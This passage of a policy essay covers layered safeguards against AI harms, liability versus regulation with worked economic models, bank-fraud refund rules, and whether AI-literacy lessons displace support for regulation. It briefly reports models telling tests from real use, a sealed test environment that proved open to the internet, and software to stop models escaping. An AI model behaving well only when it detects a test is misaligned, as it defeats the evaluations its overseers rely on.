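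Putting a person in the process adds an independent check only if that person has other information and the time to use it. A bank customer who rings her son back to check that a call really came from him may be poor at recognising cloned voices, but her check doesn't depend on the phone company's filter or the bank's fraud software. A bank analyst who sees only the software's risk score is far less independent of the software, and automation bias makes him even more likely to agree with it.

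Separate organisations can also miss the same mistake. Anthropic and its testing partner were separate companies, yet neither knew that the test environment had an open internet connection. A government inspector would have discovered the connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, but not by reading the companies' documents, which described it as sealed.

Legal safeguards can protect against commercial pressure, which often weakens technical and human safeguards together. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, weaken its filters and cut staff training at once, and a binding rule makes that harder. But law mostly works by getting people to build and run other layers, so it can't stop an attack when those layers fail. Political pressure can also weaken the law if a government wants new models as urgently as the companies do. In *Democratic governance of frontier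 AI, part II*, OpenAI itself cites the Hugging Face incident and urges governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In this case, one layer made up for doubts about another. The report also warns that such tests have become less reliable, as models more often distinguish a test from real use. More tests may not remove this common cause of failure, since a model that recognises one test and behaves well may recognise the next.

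There is little evidence on how well combinations of safeguards work. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". Developers could fill one of those gaps by running the same test attacks against two layers and counting how many get through both. If each layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get through both. If 50 do, the second layer is providing much less protection than its own test results suggest, and the developer should look for what the two layers have in common before adding a third.

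## Does legal liability add to technical protection and user care, or replace them?

The law can get companies to run safeguards by ordering them to do so before anyone is hurt (ex ante regulation) or by making them pay when something goes wrong (ex post liability). Liability can also change how careful users are.

### Rules before harm, payment after it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argues that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know their own risks better than a regulator does, because each can then choose precautions that suit its case. Regulation has an advantage when a company could do more harm than it could pay for. A firm worth £1 million loses no more in a £200 million accident than in a £2 million one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Regulation also has an advantage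 when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they can't trace the harm to anyone.

Regulation and liability also differ in what they cost to run. Inspectors have to visit companies that never hurt anyone, while courts act only after harm. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) argues that courts should therefore examine a company's conduct in more detail than regulators do. But lawsuits are expensive too. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

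An AI developer usually knows its model better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But the victim of a cloned voice can rarely tell which program made it, and no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Using both tools can be better than using either alone. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how such harm varies across companies. Under liability, a company chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

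x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the chance that the company is sued, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. If q is less than one, or y is less than h, the company spends too little.

Suppose that an accident would cost £4 million at half of all AI developers and £36 million at the other half, that every developer could afford to pay, and that the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−x), where x is a developer's safety spending in millions of pounds. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it sets one minimum for everyone. The best single minimum is £3.0 million, which suits an accident of average size but is too high for the safer developers and too low for the more dangerous ones. If developers instead face only liability, and victims sue after 60 per cent of accidents, the safer developers spend £0.9 million and the more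 dangerous ones £3.1 million. When liability is combined with a minimum, the best minimum drops to £1.4 million. The safer developers spend that amount, and the more dangerous ones still spend £3.1 million because they could be sued.

| Policy | Average cost per developer (precautions plus expected harm) |
|---|---|
| Neither | £20.00m |
| Regulation alone | £4.00m |
| Liability alone | £3.64m |
| Both | £3.56m |

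Liability saves £16.4 million per developer without regulation, but only about £0.4 million with it. Liability and regulation are therefore substitutes, even though the best policy uses both. Adding regulation to liability saves just £0.08 million, so a government would have to check that its inspectors cost less than that. Regulation would save much more if fewer victims sued.

### When nobody knows what a court will demand

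So far, developers have paid for any accident that led to a lawsuit, which is called strict liability. Under the more common rule of negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. A company that knew the court's standard would meet it and stop there. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, an early version of an influential 1990 article, ask what happens if the company has to guess. It then minimises

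C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C is the cost of precautions, A is the expected harm and R is the chance that the court will find the precautions inadequate. Extra care reduces both A and R. The fall in R can push the company to do too much, since a little more care might let it escape payment altogether. But the chance of escaping payment anyway weakens its reason to reduce A, which can lead it to do too little.

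The balance depends on how uncertain the legal standard is. Suppose the expected harm is £20 million × e^(−x), so the best level of spending is again £3.0 million. If the company thinks the court is equally likely to demand any amount from nothing to £6 million, it spends £2.7 million. If it is sure the standard lies between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, it spends £3.2 million, because a little more spending greatly improves its chances in court.

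A safety regulation can correct the underspending. Kolstad and colleagues assume that no court will accept less than the regulatory minimum, so the company rules out the lowest standards and expects the court to require more. In the first case, a minimum of £2.0 million is enough to make the company spend the ideal £3.0 million, while a minimum of £3.0 million would make it spend too much, £3.2 million. The regulator should therefore set a lower minimum than it would without liability. In the second case, where the company already overspends, any minimum high enough to have an effect makes it overspend more.

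Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. AI is in a similar position now, since courts have hardly begun to decide what care a developer owes. This uncertainty favours adding a modest minimum standard to liability, but the minimum may need to change as court decisions make the law clearer.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The formula treats expected harm as the same whether or not the court finds the company negligent, but a court may demand more care after a worse accident. They show that the argument holds if, as the figures above assume, the company pays for average rather than actual harm and the court's view of the standard is unrelated to the chance of an accident.

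### Companies that can't pay

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, has a more basic objection to both models. In the one by Kolstad and colleagues, a regulator could require the ideal level of care, so there is no reason to have liability. In Shavell's, courts could make up for missing lawsuits by awarding higher damages. If a developer pays after only 60 per cent of accidents, an award of £60 million for £36 million of harm gives it the right incentive. Schmitz proves that when courts do this and all companies are equally wealthy, combining liability and regulation is never better than using the better one alone.

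But companies are not equally wealthy. Suppose half of the developers in the example are start-ups with no money, and the rest can pay any award. The threat of damages does not affect the start-ups, so only the legal minimum makes them careful. The threat does lead established companies with dangerous products to spend more than the minimum. The best minimum is £2.7 million, lower than the £3.0 million that would be right without liability, because the minimum also imposes needless costs on established companies with safer products.

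Schmitz points out that a regulator could avoid this compromise by applying the minimum only to poor companies and leaving rich ones to the courts. Each company would then face only one of the tools. However, such a law might violate the principle of equal treatment.

This argument applies well to AI. A hobbyist and a large company can both release a voice-cloning program, but only the company could compensate the program's victims. No developer could compensate the victims of the very largest harms.

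### When the user can also prevent the loss

These models leave out what users do to protect themselves. Suppose an AI bookkeeping tool has a 10 per cent chance each year of making an error that costs its user £10,000. The developer could reduce that chance to 4 per cent by spending £200 per user on testing. The user could reduce it to 5 per cent by checking the accounts, which takes £150 worth of her time. If both act, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

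| Rule | Does the developer test? | Does the user check? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | £650 |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | £600 |
| Strict liability with a defence of user carelessness | Yes | Yes | £550 |

With no liability, testing saves the developer nothing, though it would test anyway if customers knew exactly how risky each tool was and paid less for the worse ones. Under strict liability, the user gets her money back whatever she does, so she doesn't check. With the defence, the developer pays only if she has checked, so she spends £150 to avoid an expected loss of £400, and the developer spends £200 to reduce its expected payments from £500 to £200. This is the standard result in Shavell's survey of accident law: such a defence leads both sides to take the right amount of care.

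Testing and checking are still substitutes, because a check saves £500 a year if the developer hasn't tested but only £200 if it has. Even the smaller saving is more than the £150 a check costs, so both testing and checking are worthwhile in this case.

As technical safeguards improve, the law should require less of users. Suppose that better testing, at the same price, reduces the chance of a £10,000 loss to 2 per cent, or to 1 per cent if the user also spends £150 on a check. Her check now reduces the expected loss by only £100, so it isn't worth doing. But if the courts still require it, she will check anyway, because otherwise she would face an expected loss of £200. A standard of care that was right for an early AI model could therefore waste a great deal of users' time a few years later.

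When one party's care is enough to prevent an accident, lawyers often say that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it more cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that this works badly when neither party knows the other's costs. Precautions by one reduce the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other. A fine for carelessness avoids this free riding if it applies whether or not an accident happens, because one party's care doesn't protect the other from a fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they assume an ideal regulator that companies can't influence.

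### Users who can stay away

People can also protect themselves by using a dangerous product less, or not at all. A developer has to pay for the full harm if the law is to make it limit how widely it sells a risky tool, but users would have to bear the full harm themselves to limit how much they rely on it. Shavell concludes in his survey that no ordinary liability rule can do both.

*The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) studies accidents in which potential victims can change their exposure to the danger. Money can't fully compensate these victims because the accident may kill or seriously injure them. A patient deciding whether to follow an AI system's medical advice is in this position. The paper finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases, and that the best policy may combine it with safety regulation.

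In the earlier models, liability allowed the regulator to require less. Here the complementarity is stronger, because regulation can allow courts to set a higher and more efficient standard of negligence. The regulatory minimum should still be lower than the courts' standard. This fits the common legal doctrines that a company is negligent if it breaks a safety regulation, and that obeying the regulation doesn't rule out negligence.

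Incomplete compensation can also leave people stuck in an inefficient arrangement. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) shows that when either the injurer or the victim can take care, several outcomes can be stable, including inefficient ones. For example, patients who expect a medical AI to be careless might check all its advice with a doctor. Its developer would then face few claims and have little reason to improve it, even if improving it would cost less than the appointments. Punitive damages make such an outcome less likely but don't rule it out.

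### Who paid for phantom withdrawals?

In the early 1990s, American banks had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Regulators had imposed this rule after a court accepted a customer's word over that of Citibank's experts. British banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault, and accused customers who complained of lying, being mistaken or being the victims of friends or relatives.

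In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the computer-security researcher Ross Anderson found that most cash machine fraud arose from mistakes in setting up and managing the machines rather than from clever attacks on the encryption. Only the banks could correct those mistakes. A customer who kept her PIN secret still could not stop a bank employee from issuing a second card for her account.

*Why Information Security is Hard* reports that American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks also spent less on security but used the money more effectively. For example, *Liability and Computer Security* reports that British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted them with ordinary software and, in high-risk cities such as New York, installed cameras at cash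 machines to settle disputes. The paper concludes that the real purpose of the British hardware was to help banks win arguments with customers.

Liability therefore seems to have changed both how much protection banks bought and what kind. Because British banks denied every complaint, they also knew less about their own weaknesses. They kept no central record of complaints, which could have revealed a pattern, and dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught.

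British bankers feared that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of false claims. In the United States, dishonest claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. This is good evidence that few customers lied, but it doesn't show whether honest customers became more careless with their cards.

The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in more than their liability rules. Anderson was also advising customers who were suing British banks. But banks that turn complaints away probably record too little fraud, so the true gap may have been wider than the recorded one.

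More recent American figures show a similar pattern. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore sorted losses reported to the FBI by who usually bears them. In 2023, people reported $628 million in losses from crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion from crimes for which they usually aren't. Since 2021, the first figure had fallen by almost a third and the second had risen by more than two-thirds. Moore argues that criminals have moved to the crimes that nobody powerful has a reason to stop.

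That may be right, but these figures can't establish it. Investment fraud and fake business invoices account for about two-thirds of the larger sum, and a victim can lose far more to either one than to a stolen card. People whose bank has already refunded them also have less reason to tell the FBI.

### Britain's scam refunds

Britain's duty to refund scam victims resembles strict liability with a defence of user carelessness, so it offers a test of whether the theory works in practice.

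The results for fraud are mostly encouraging. Frontier Economics estimated that yearly losses fell by £73 million, and A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports about 35,000 fewer scams. Firms now refund 65 per cent of all scam losses, up from 54 per cent, and 97 per cent for claims that the duty covers.

Banks also strengthened their controls, as the theory predicts. Frontier Economics calls the duty a significant reason for this, but not the only one. Publicity is a rival explanation. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) notes that the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) had been publishing data on firms' fraud and refunds since October 2023, a year before the duty began. Some banks may have improved their controls mainly to avoid a poor ranking.

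Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* concludes that the fall in fraud probably outweighed both the banks' costs and any fraud that moved to payments outside the duty, but that the longer-term effects on competition and innovation are uncertain. UK Finance objects that the evaluation misses scams that victims are slow to notice, such as romance fraud, where victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. If these scams are growing, as UK Finance reports, the true fall in fraud is smaller than the estimate.

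The evaluation found no significant moral hazard among customers. Firms still reject a small share of claims for lack of caution, 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), but carelessness is hard to prove. The fall in the number of scams is somewhat better evidence, since a large increase in carelessness should have raised that number, but stronger bank controls could have hidden a modest increase.

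Carelessness could still increase as the policy becomes better known. In the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, 71 per cent of people who had fallen for a scam were unaware of the policy, and 49 per cent had not tried to get a refund. A bank could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its customers about the policy and comparing how often the two halves heed its warnings.

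There is also reason to expect any increase to be small. A scam causes distress that no refund covers, so a bank customer still has something to lose, like the patients in D'Antoni and Tabbach's model. An employee who approves an AI system's mistake may have much less to lose when the money is her employer's, so the British result is a weaker guide to carelessness at work.

The duty also leaves out some of the companies best placed to prevent scams. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to find their victims. If a few platforms account for most of the losses, the banks will have a stronger case for making those platforms share the cost.

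### Taking the blame for a machine

The defence that a user was careless works only if the user was able to be careful. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

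In an extreme case involving British cash machines, a police constable came home from holiday to find his bank account empty and complained about six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not recall making. His bank had him prosecuted for trying to obtain money by deception. The court convicted him even though it emerged at the trial that the bank had never properly investigated the withdrawals, and that another 150 to 200 disputed transactions had also gone uninvestigated.

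AI can put people in a similar position, though less dramatically. The clinicians in the knee-scan study knew about automation bias and still followed some of the AI's wrong diagnoses without realising it. Suppose the bookkeeping tool's users likewise never manage the check that the law expects of them. The developer then never has to pay, so it doesn't test, and the expected loss is £1,000 a year, the same as if nobody took any precautions. Strict liability without the defence would cost £600. The rule that was best when users could check is now the worst of the three, or equal worst if users also fail to check when they bear the loss themselves.

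Courts could avoid this by asking whether an ordinary user, with the time and information she had, would have caught the error. They could also ask whether the developer's design made checking harder, since a company that profits from fast approvals shouldn't be able to blame its users for approving quickly.

European law is about to make it easier to hold producers of AI liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence. The directive also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Producers can contest either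 presumption.

These presumptions shift part of the burden of proof, much as the American rule on cash machines did, and make it more likely that a harmful product will cost its maker money. But the directive lets courts reduce an injured person's compensation if her own fault contributed to the harm, so judges will still have to decide how much checking to expect of people who use AI. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from the bookkeeping error and the £4,000 scam. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, from its work programme in February 2025, and nothing has replaced it.

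### A promise to pay as evidence of oversight

Liability might also help preserve human skill by letting companies prove they have it. Suppose a client buys an AI-written report, and the seller says experts are ready to correct it. The client can find out whether the seller has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice a serious error. Regulators have the same difficulty checking that people can override high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act requires. Bauer, whose firm advises companies on compliance and whose practitioners' handbook draws on this research, argues that a contract can solve the problem if the seller promises to pay a large sum if the work proves faulty. Competent experts make faulty work less likely, so the promise costs a seller that has them less than one that only pretends to.

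For the promise to work, it has to be large enough to compensate the client even though she can't always prove a failure. If the work is worth v and she can prove a failure with probability θ, the payment must be at least v/θ. It also can't exceed what the seller is able to pay or what a court will enforce. Bauer writes the chance of proof as

θ = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

where θ₀ is the chance when the AI that does the work and the AI that verifies it are unrelated, ξ is how heavily both depend on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that they have in common.

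If the work is worth £100,000 and the chance of proof, θ₀, is 80 per cent, the promise has to be £125,000. If ξκ is a half, that chance drops to 40 per cent and the promise has to be £250,000. Correlated failure therefore weakens the technical check and makes the legal one more expensive.

A court might refuse to enforce such a promise. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have struck down an agreed payment for breach of contract only if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Bauer sees the problem as circular. If no seller can make a credible promise, judges see no market for human oversight and so no interest to protect. They then award compensation only for the actual loss, which prevents sellers from making credible promises. But if people expect courts to enforce larger sums, the promises are credible, the market exists and judges have an interest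 to recognise.

In Bauer's calibration for England, the tipping point is a payment of 1.77 times the actual loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough and sellers could no longer pay that much, the market would move to the worse outcome and stay there even after cover returned. Some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026, so there is some real risk of this. However, Bauer thinks companies could word their contracts so that the payment no longer counts as a penalty for breach, which would limit the damage.

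Bauer chose the model's figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from market data. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as an interest worth protecting. A computer check of the core of the proof confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that judges behave as the model assumes. Bauer also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about such questions.

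Even an enforceable promise to pay for mistakes might reveal little about whether the seller's experts are competent. A seller whose AI is nearly always right could make the same promise without any competent staff, because it would seldom have to pay. Insurance can make the promise even less informative. Bauer notes that cover from an insurer that doesn't monitor the seller carries no information, however large it is. A client or an insurer could test whether the experts catch mistakes by planting some in the AI's drafts and counting how many they find.

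## Does teaching people to protect themselves weaken support for rules?

A course in spotting AI scams may change what the people who take it want from the law. It also gives a government something to offer instead of a law, which can weaken support for the law even among people who never take the course. The best-known argument that education displaces regulation is mainly about this second effect, while most surveys on AI are about what people know.

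### The displacement argument

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) divides remedies for social problems into "i-frame" remedies, which help individuals do better under the existing rules, and "s-frame" remedies, which change the rules. Lessons in recognising cloned voices are an i-frame remedy, while Britain's rule on refunding scam victims is an s-frame one. The label depends on whose behaviour is at issue. A warning in a banking app is i-frame for customers, who can still click past it, but a law requiring banks to show the warning is s-frame because it changes the rules for banks.

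Chater and Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who spent about two decades designing i-frame remedies, now think much of their field made a mistake, partly because the benefits were small. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that try to steer people's choices without forcing them. The average impact was 1.4 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for trials in academic journals. They are more worried that i-frame remedies "may draw attention and support from crucial s-frame changes".

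Researchers give several psychological reasons to expect that teaching people to protect themselves weakens support for rules. One is that people tend to treat responsibility as something to divide up, so the more they blame a careless user, the less they blame the company that made the product. Another is that acting on a danger makes it less frightening. American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change, for example, were less supportive of government climate policy. But those farmers chose to adapt, so their views may have differed from other farmers' views before they did.

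Teaching people to protect themselves can also displace rules without changing public opinion. Ministers have limited time, and a literacy campaign takes up some of it. Chater and Loewenstein add that the demand for randomised trials favours individual remedies, because researchers can give a lesson to half of a company's staff but can rarely apply a law to half of a country. The evidence on fraud fits this pattern, with several large trials of phishing lessons but none of Britain's refund duty. A minister who insists on trial evidence will find it for lessons, even though the lessons achieve little.

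### A green default and a carbon tax

The most direct evidence that Chater and Loewenstein cite is a set of six experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019). Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also introduce a "green default", which would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out. This group could choose the tax, the default, both or neither, so choosing one did not rule out the other.

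The table shows the share who supported the tax. In the last two rows, everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which one came first.

| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Default also available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| 399 other people, tax described as costly | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, tax described as costly | 45% | 26% |
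| 400 other people, tax described as costly, pension default instead | 44% | 44% |
| Members of the public, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |

One experiment described the tax neutrally to about half of its 800 participants and as costly to the rest. Support fell by almost the same amount in both groups. Neither fall was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers found an effect when they analysed the groups together. The pension default, which would enrol workers in a savings plan, made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the default either.

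If the default can substitute for the tax, some people could sensibly stop supporting the tax because they no longer think it is worth its cost. But participants generally rated the default as at least as effective as the tax, whereas the researchers consider the tax far more effective.

In the final experiment, the researchers corrected this impression by telling some people that the default would have little total effect. Support for the tax was 72 per cent in this group, compared with 60 per cent among people who considered the default first without this information and 70 per cent among those who considered the tax first. Support for the default itself hardly changed. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well, so the wish to avoid a cost seems to matter too.

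Most participants were online workers earning 50 cents for five minutes, and their choices had no consequences. Graduates who had worked on public policy showed the same pattern, but real officials also have to answer to parties and lobbyists and work within budgets. Loewenstein co-wrote both the displacement argument and the best evidence for it, so independent tests are more important.

The experiments apply to AI only by analogy. A green default works without anyone learning anything, so it is more like a filter that users can switch off than like a course. The researchers suggest that a campaign teaching people to cut their own emissions might reduce support for the green default, because the campaign would seem even less intrusive, but they didn't test this. If AI lessons can displace rules, they are most likely to do so when voters overestimate how well the lessons work and expect the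 rule to burden them. A ban on anonymous accounts would inconvenience many people, who might welcome an alternative. A refund duty paid for by banks would burden voters less, so they would have less reason to want one.

### Critics and spillovers

Chater and Loewenstein's article attracted dozens of responses from other researchers. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge* and worked on regulation in the White House, said he had never seen a nudge displace a stronger policy. He called the survey experiments "unreliable non-evidence". He also argued that a list of 100 reasons why reform fails in an area such as climate policy would not include behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for individual remedies.

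In their reply, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein agree that displacement is not among the main causes of slow progress on climate change. But they say other senior policymakers have told them of cases in which the promise of a nudge reduced support for a stronger measure. Both sides' recollections are weak evidence, because an official may not notice when the availability of a nudge stops anyone from proposing a stronger measure, and one who remembers such a case can't be sure the stronger measure would otherwise have passed.

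Studies of what happens after people act on a problem give mixed results. In Japan, Werfel asked randomly chosen households to report what they had done to save energy, and these households became less supportive of a carbon tax. Werfel attributes this to a stronger belief in the importance of individual action compared with regulation. This study is more like the case of AI literacy than the green default is, because it concerns people's sense of their own competence. Asking people to list the ways they protect themselves from scams might have a similar effect.

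A meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for policy. Two critics, Zhao and Chen, cite another meta-analysis that found no consistent negative effect, but that study tested whether one green behaviour discourages another, not whether it reduces support for policy.

Some measures increase support for others. After England introduced a charge for plastic bags, support for other charges on plastic waste rose. Chater and Loewenstein point out that the charge was itself a rule, so the example doesn't show that individual remedies build support for rules. The example does fit how British banks responded to the refund duty.

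A technical remedy can have a similar effect. In a 2021 study by Cherry and colleagues, people who read about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, became more supportive of a carbon tax. Perhaps the thought of needing such a drastic remedy alarmed them. News that AI developers need software to stop their models from escaping could have the same effect on voters.

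Chater and Loewenstein doubt that targeted lessons change the behaviour they aim at, but concede that a better-educated public is almost certainly more likely to vote for wise policies. They also agree with several critics that individual and systemic remedies can reinforce each other. They object to policymakers who have "overbought" individual remedies in the hope of avoiding harder decisions. When Viviane Reding, as a European commissioner, called information and education more important than regulation, she was likewise treating the two as alternatives.

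### How much displacement would cancel the benefit?

Even if lessons reduce support for rules, they may still be worth having. Suppose 20,000 people will fall victim to scams. A course would prevent a tenth of these cases, and a proposed law with an even chance of passing would prevent half of those that remained. Without the course, the expected number of victims is 15,000. With the course, it is 13,500 if the law's chances stay the same. The course increases the expected number of victims only if it cuts the law's chance of passing from a half to less than a third.

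Displacement is more harmful when the law is stronger. If the law would prevent nine-tenths of cases, the expected number of victims without the course is 11,000. The course then does net harm if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than about 7 percentage points, from 50 to 43 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest when a weak course competes with a strong law, as the green default did with the carbon tax.

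The experiments measured falls of 8 to 19 points in support for rules, not in the likelihood that a law passes. A fall in support from 90 to 75 per cent might change nothing, while a fall from 55 to 45 per cent could decide a referendum. Lawmakers also ignore public opinion fairly often, so they may pass an unpopular law or reject a popular one.

### Do people who know more about AI want more rules?

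Surveys suggest that people who know more about AI usually support regulating it somewhat more. In the largest survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries three factual questions about AI. Respondents had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. Only the roughly 3,270 people who answered all three correctly counted as having high knowledge.

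On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, the high-knowledge group scored a modest 0.26 points higher than everyone else, after adjustment for age, education, income and other differences. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

The adjusted figure of 0.26 may leave out part of the effect of knowledge. Learning about AI may make people worry more, and worry may make them want rules, but the adjustment compares people who are equally worried about AI.

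Careless answers may push the figure the other way. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention test. People who click at random will seldom get three factual questions right, and their answers on the regulation scale will average 4, well below the overall mean of 5.3. If knowledge made no difference, everyone who read the questions averaged 5.4, and 15 per cent of the low-knowledge group clicked at random, that group would average about 5.2, which would account for most of the observed gap. Lundgren and Tallberg showed that their main results hold among attentive respondents, but those results concern the design of regulation, which is a different question.

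The survey also measured general knowledge about AI, not discernment. A person can know that Anthropic is an AI company and still fall for a cloned voice. High-knowledge respondents put no more weight than others on safety compared with innovation, but they more strongly preferred regulation by governments to regulation by technology firms. This is some evidence against the idea that informed people are content to leave regulation to the industry.

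*When Citizens Support AI Policies* (2023), an American survey described by the University of Florida, also links knowledge to support for rules. People who followed news about AI discussed it more, scored higher on AI literacy and were more supportive of regulation, though the pattern was not equally strong for everyone. The sequence from news to support is an assumption, and support could come first, because people who already want AI regulated have more reason to follow news about it.

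Technical expertise may not increase support for rules. *What governs attitudes towards AI* compares 3,524 American adults with 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. The technology workers were more supportive of using AI but no more supportive of regulating it. They know more about how AI works than most people, but many also expect to earn a living from it. A similar mix of knowledge and financial interest may explain why well-educated, well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gave less priority to safety.

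### Believing that other people are easier to fool

A person who is sure she can recognise deepfakes might still want a law against them because she doubts that her neighbours can. Psychologists use the term *third-person perception* for the belief that media influence other people more than oneself. If training makes people more confident in themselves but not in others, it could increase demand for rules.

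*Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) tested this idea on 1,361 people in Switzerland, where voters can decide on laws in referendums. On a seven-point scale, respondents put the influence of deepfakes on their own opinions at 3.5 and on the Swiss population at 4.7. Support for regulation was slightly higher among people who thought others were more strongly influenced, by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of presumed influence.

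That figure describes how much people think others are influenced, not how much more influenced they think others are than themselves. If the difference itself mattered, people who felt less influenced themselves should also have wanted more regulation. They tended to, but the result was not statistically significant.

More surprisingly, support for regulation rose with people's confidence that they could recognise deepfakes, by 0.05 points for each extra point of confidence. Vogler and colleagues had predicted the opposite before the survey. The association is very small, but it counts against the view that confident people see no need for rules. The questions measured people's confidence rather than their actual ability, and Swiss respondents were not especially confident, averaging 3.4 out of 7.

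People's view of the danger mattered much more. Each extra point of perceived risk to the media went with 0.33 points more support for regulation. A single survey can't establish the effects of a course, but if these figures did describe them, a course that raised people's confidence and their estimate of other people's gullibility by one point each would add 0.12 points of support. If it also reassured them enough to lower the perceived risk to the media by one point, support would fall by about 0.2 points overall. The effect of a course on support for rules may therefore depend less on the skills it teaches than on whether it leaves students more or less worried.

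The Swiss survey used "regulation" broadly. Its four questions on the subject covered banning deepfakes, a law to ban them, regulation by the government and regulation by internet companies. Someone who wanted Google and Facebook to deal with the problem on their own would also have scored as somewhat supportive.

People who think others are gullible may want education rather than rules. Vogler and colleagues cite an American study of fake news by Jang and Kim (2018), in which such people were more supportive of media-literacy programmes but not of regulation. Other researchers have linked the same belief to support for regulating online platforms in the United States, Britain and South Korea. A voter who feels confident after taking a media-literacy course might therefore favour either rules to protect other people or the same training for them.

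### What happens when researchers teach people about AI?

Only an experiment can show whether learning about AI changes what a person wants from the law. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the control group knew that large language models work by prediction, yet 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

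The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to read one of three invented political statements about how these technologies affect the economy. A pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. A balanced statement, which described both benefits and dangers, increased it by 4.0. A lesson can therefore raise or lower demand for rules, depending on its content. A balanced lesson seems more likely to raise it, at least if people respond more strongly to dangers than to benefits, as they did here.

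All three statements also slightly increased support for regulation and for education spending, though some of the increases could be due to chance. At least in Battiston and colleagues' study, participants did not treat education and rules as alternatives.

The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition, even though the balanced statement increased the share who wanted politicians to act. Each statement ended with a politician's promise to act, which may have made readers feel that someone was already dealing with the problem. If so, this is a mild form of displacement, in which a promise alone reduces the pressure for a remedy. Stated willingness was a poor guide to action anyway, since only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition on the website.

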